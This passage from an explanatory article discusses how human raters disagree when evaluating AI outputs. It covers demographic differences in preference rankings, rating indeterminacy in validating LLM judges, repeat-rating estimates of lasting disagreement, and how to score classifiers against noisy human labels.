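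Ranks exaggerate small differences, and many of the lower-ranked systems were statistically indistinguishable, so part of the 2.8 is probably noise. But the groups were of similar size, so noise doesn't easily explain why age mattered about twice as much as the other two characteristics. The paper concludes that a single leaderboard is insufficient. Prolific's own introduction, *HUMAINE*, which covers an earlier release with 27 systems, reports that group differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. These conclusions are compatible, since a developer choosing the most popular system for everyone could use the overall ranking, while one building a product for people over 55 should look at that group's ranking.

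HUMAINE collected 119,890 judgements on five questions, or about one comparison per participant. This largely avoids counting one person's preference many times. But the data can't show whether an age group contains two subgroups with different preferences, because nobody made enough comparisons to reveal a consistent preference. And because the model just adds its three adjustments together, it can't represent a preference found only among, say, older Democrats.

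### When several ratings are acceptable

Raters can give different answers without disagreeing. If an instruction can be read in two ways, one person may consider both "harmful" and "harmless" reasonable and pick one because the form demands it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy. They separate the options that a rater finds acceptable, the response set $S$, from the choice the rater makes within it:

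$$P(\text{rater picks } k) = \sum_S P(S)\,P(k \mid S)$$

A forced choice records only the left-hand side, and many combinations of the two terms on the right could have produced it. In this invented example, people who accept either label pick "harmful" a quarter of the time:

| | Accept only "harmful" | Accept only "harmless" | Accept either | Pick "harmful" | Accept "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
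| Output 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Output 2 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The forced choices are identical, although far more people would accept that output 1 is harmful. Suppose an AI judge has the same response sets as people but always picks "harmful" when it accepts both labels. It would label output 1 "harmful" 70% of the time, compared with 40% for people, and a researcher would mark it down even though it accepts the same labels as people do.

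Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every option they consider acceptable, then comparing people and AI judges on these response sets. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial AI systems acting as judges, the usual forced-choice methods selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The existing data sets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers simulated a range of possible human response sets. The best forced-choice measure did almost as well as theirs when fewer than roughly 20–30% of the people who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one.

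Marking all acceptable options takes raters more effort, but not every item needs it. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items and using them to correct the rest worked nearly as well. An easier solution is to define the task fully, for example with a "maybe" or "tie" option and a rule for when to use it. The rule matters because a tie could otherwise mean either that the systems were equally safe or that safety never came up. In HUMAINE, 65% of the answers about trust, ethics and safety were ties, and Prolific acknowledges that the question may not have applied to many of the conversations.

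Contested items are common enough to affect the assessment of a judge. In the three benchmarks examined in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), raters reached only partial or low consensus on more than a third of the items for every criterion. Reporting a judge's agreement separately for high-consensus and low-consensus items shows whether it fails where people agree, which is a more serious fault than failing where they disagree.

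### Whether disagreement is information or error

Many researchers now argue that disagreement is worth keeping. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) go furthest in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (German for "end in itself"), arguing that differing views should be preserved whether or not doing so improves a system. They accept that some situations require a single decision, and point to courts, which issue one ruling but record the dissenting opinions. They also ask data set creators to release each person's ratings, which all the checks in this section require.

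As evidence, Xu and colleagues cite Zhang et al. (2025), who found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two preference data sets and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite another common argument, that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as researchers collect more ratings. This persistence shows that the disagreement isn't a fluke of small panels, but it is limited evidence that raters hold different views, because errors can persist too. If a tenth of raters always click at random, researchers who collect more ratings will estimate the effect of those clicks more precisely but won't remove it.

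The opposing view is that much disagreement comes from how the study was run. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) notes that people disagree even on simple, objective tasks because of inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, and that researchers can generally fix such problems. Keeping this kind of disagreement would only preserve the study's faults. However, the paper places tasks on a spectrum, and recommends keeping disagreement where people have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. Few people on either side would deny that both kinds of disagreement exist, so they mostly differ over how much of each a particular data set contains.

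### What repeat ratings can show

Asking the same person to rate the same output again, after a delay, gives a direct estimate. Let $D_{\text{same}}$ be the average squared difference between one person's two ratings of an output, and $D_{\text{different}}$ the average squared difference between two people's ratings. The share of disagreement that comes from lasting differences between people is

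$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{different}}}$$

With yes-or-no labels, if two people disagree about 30% of outputs and one person reverses their own label on 12% when asked again, the remaining 18 points, or 60% of the disagreement, are lasting. An ordinary study without repeat ratings can't provide this figure. In the worked example, the leftover variance of 1.5 combines momentary lapses with raters' lasting reactions to particular answers. Chew and colleagues also need an index for repeated trials to define the two separately.

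The few available results differ widely between tasks:

- In *Active Learning of Ordinal Embeddings* (2022), participants judged which of eight samples of football data were most similar. When the same questions came up again later, they gave the same answer only 49% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. With so much inconsistency within each person, disagreement between people says little about their views.
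- In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their own ratings from five months earlier and 0.67 with other people's. Treating these as ordinary reliabilities, roughly two thirds of the disagreement would be people's own inconsistency.
- In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two AI responses from 1 to 5. All 24 repeat ratings of overall similarity were within one point of the original, compared with 78% of ratings by two different people. This suggests lasting differences, although 24 repeats are few, and some raters may have remembered their first answer.

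Repeat ratings can't distinguish a difference in values from a consistent misreading of the instructions, because a rater who misunderstands "harmful" the first time will misunderstand it again. Researchers need other checks, such as giving clearer instructions to a random half of the raters.

| Cause of disagreement | Same person, asked again | With clearer instructions | Across items |
|---|---|---|---|
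| Inattention | Often changes their answer | Little improvement | Mistakes even on obvious items |
| Vague instructions | Usually repeats their answer | Raters converge | Splits where the instructions are silent |
| Several acceptable answers | May switch between them | Raters converge if a rule says which to pick | Splits on borderline items |
| Differing values | Usually repeats their answer | The split remains | The same people side together |

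Raters can also review their own work. *VariErr NLI* (2024), the source of the data that Chew and colleagues reanalysed, counts a label as an error if the raters who gave it no longer stand by their reasons in a second round. One item started with two votes for "neutral" and one each for "entailment" and "contradiction". Only the "neutral" labels survived this self-review, so the other two counted as errors, although other raters had accepted the case for "contradiction". The first round took each rater about 26 hours and the second about 15.

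A researcher who can't tell why raters disagree still has to choose how to score an AI judge or classifier. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) bases the choice on two questions: whether each item has a right answer, and whether a mistake on an obvious item does the same harm as one on a borderline item. If either answer is no, the paper recommends scoring the classifier against each rater separately and averaging the scores. A mistake then lowers the score more when more people would notice it, and nobody has to decide which raters were wrong.

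If both answers are yes, human labels can be a poor substitute for the truth. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which the labels are right 90% of the time. A perfect classifier would agree with 90% of them, but so would a classifier that is right only 80% of the time and shares all the raters' mistakes. To tell the two classifiers apart, researchers need the real answers for at least some of the items, such as biopsy results for a set of scans.
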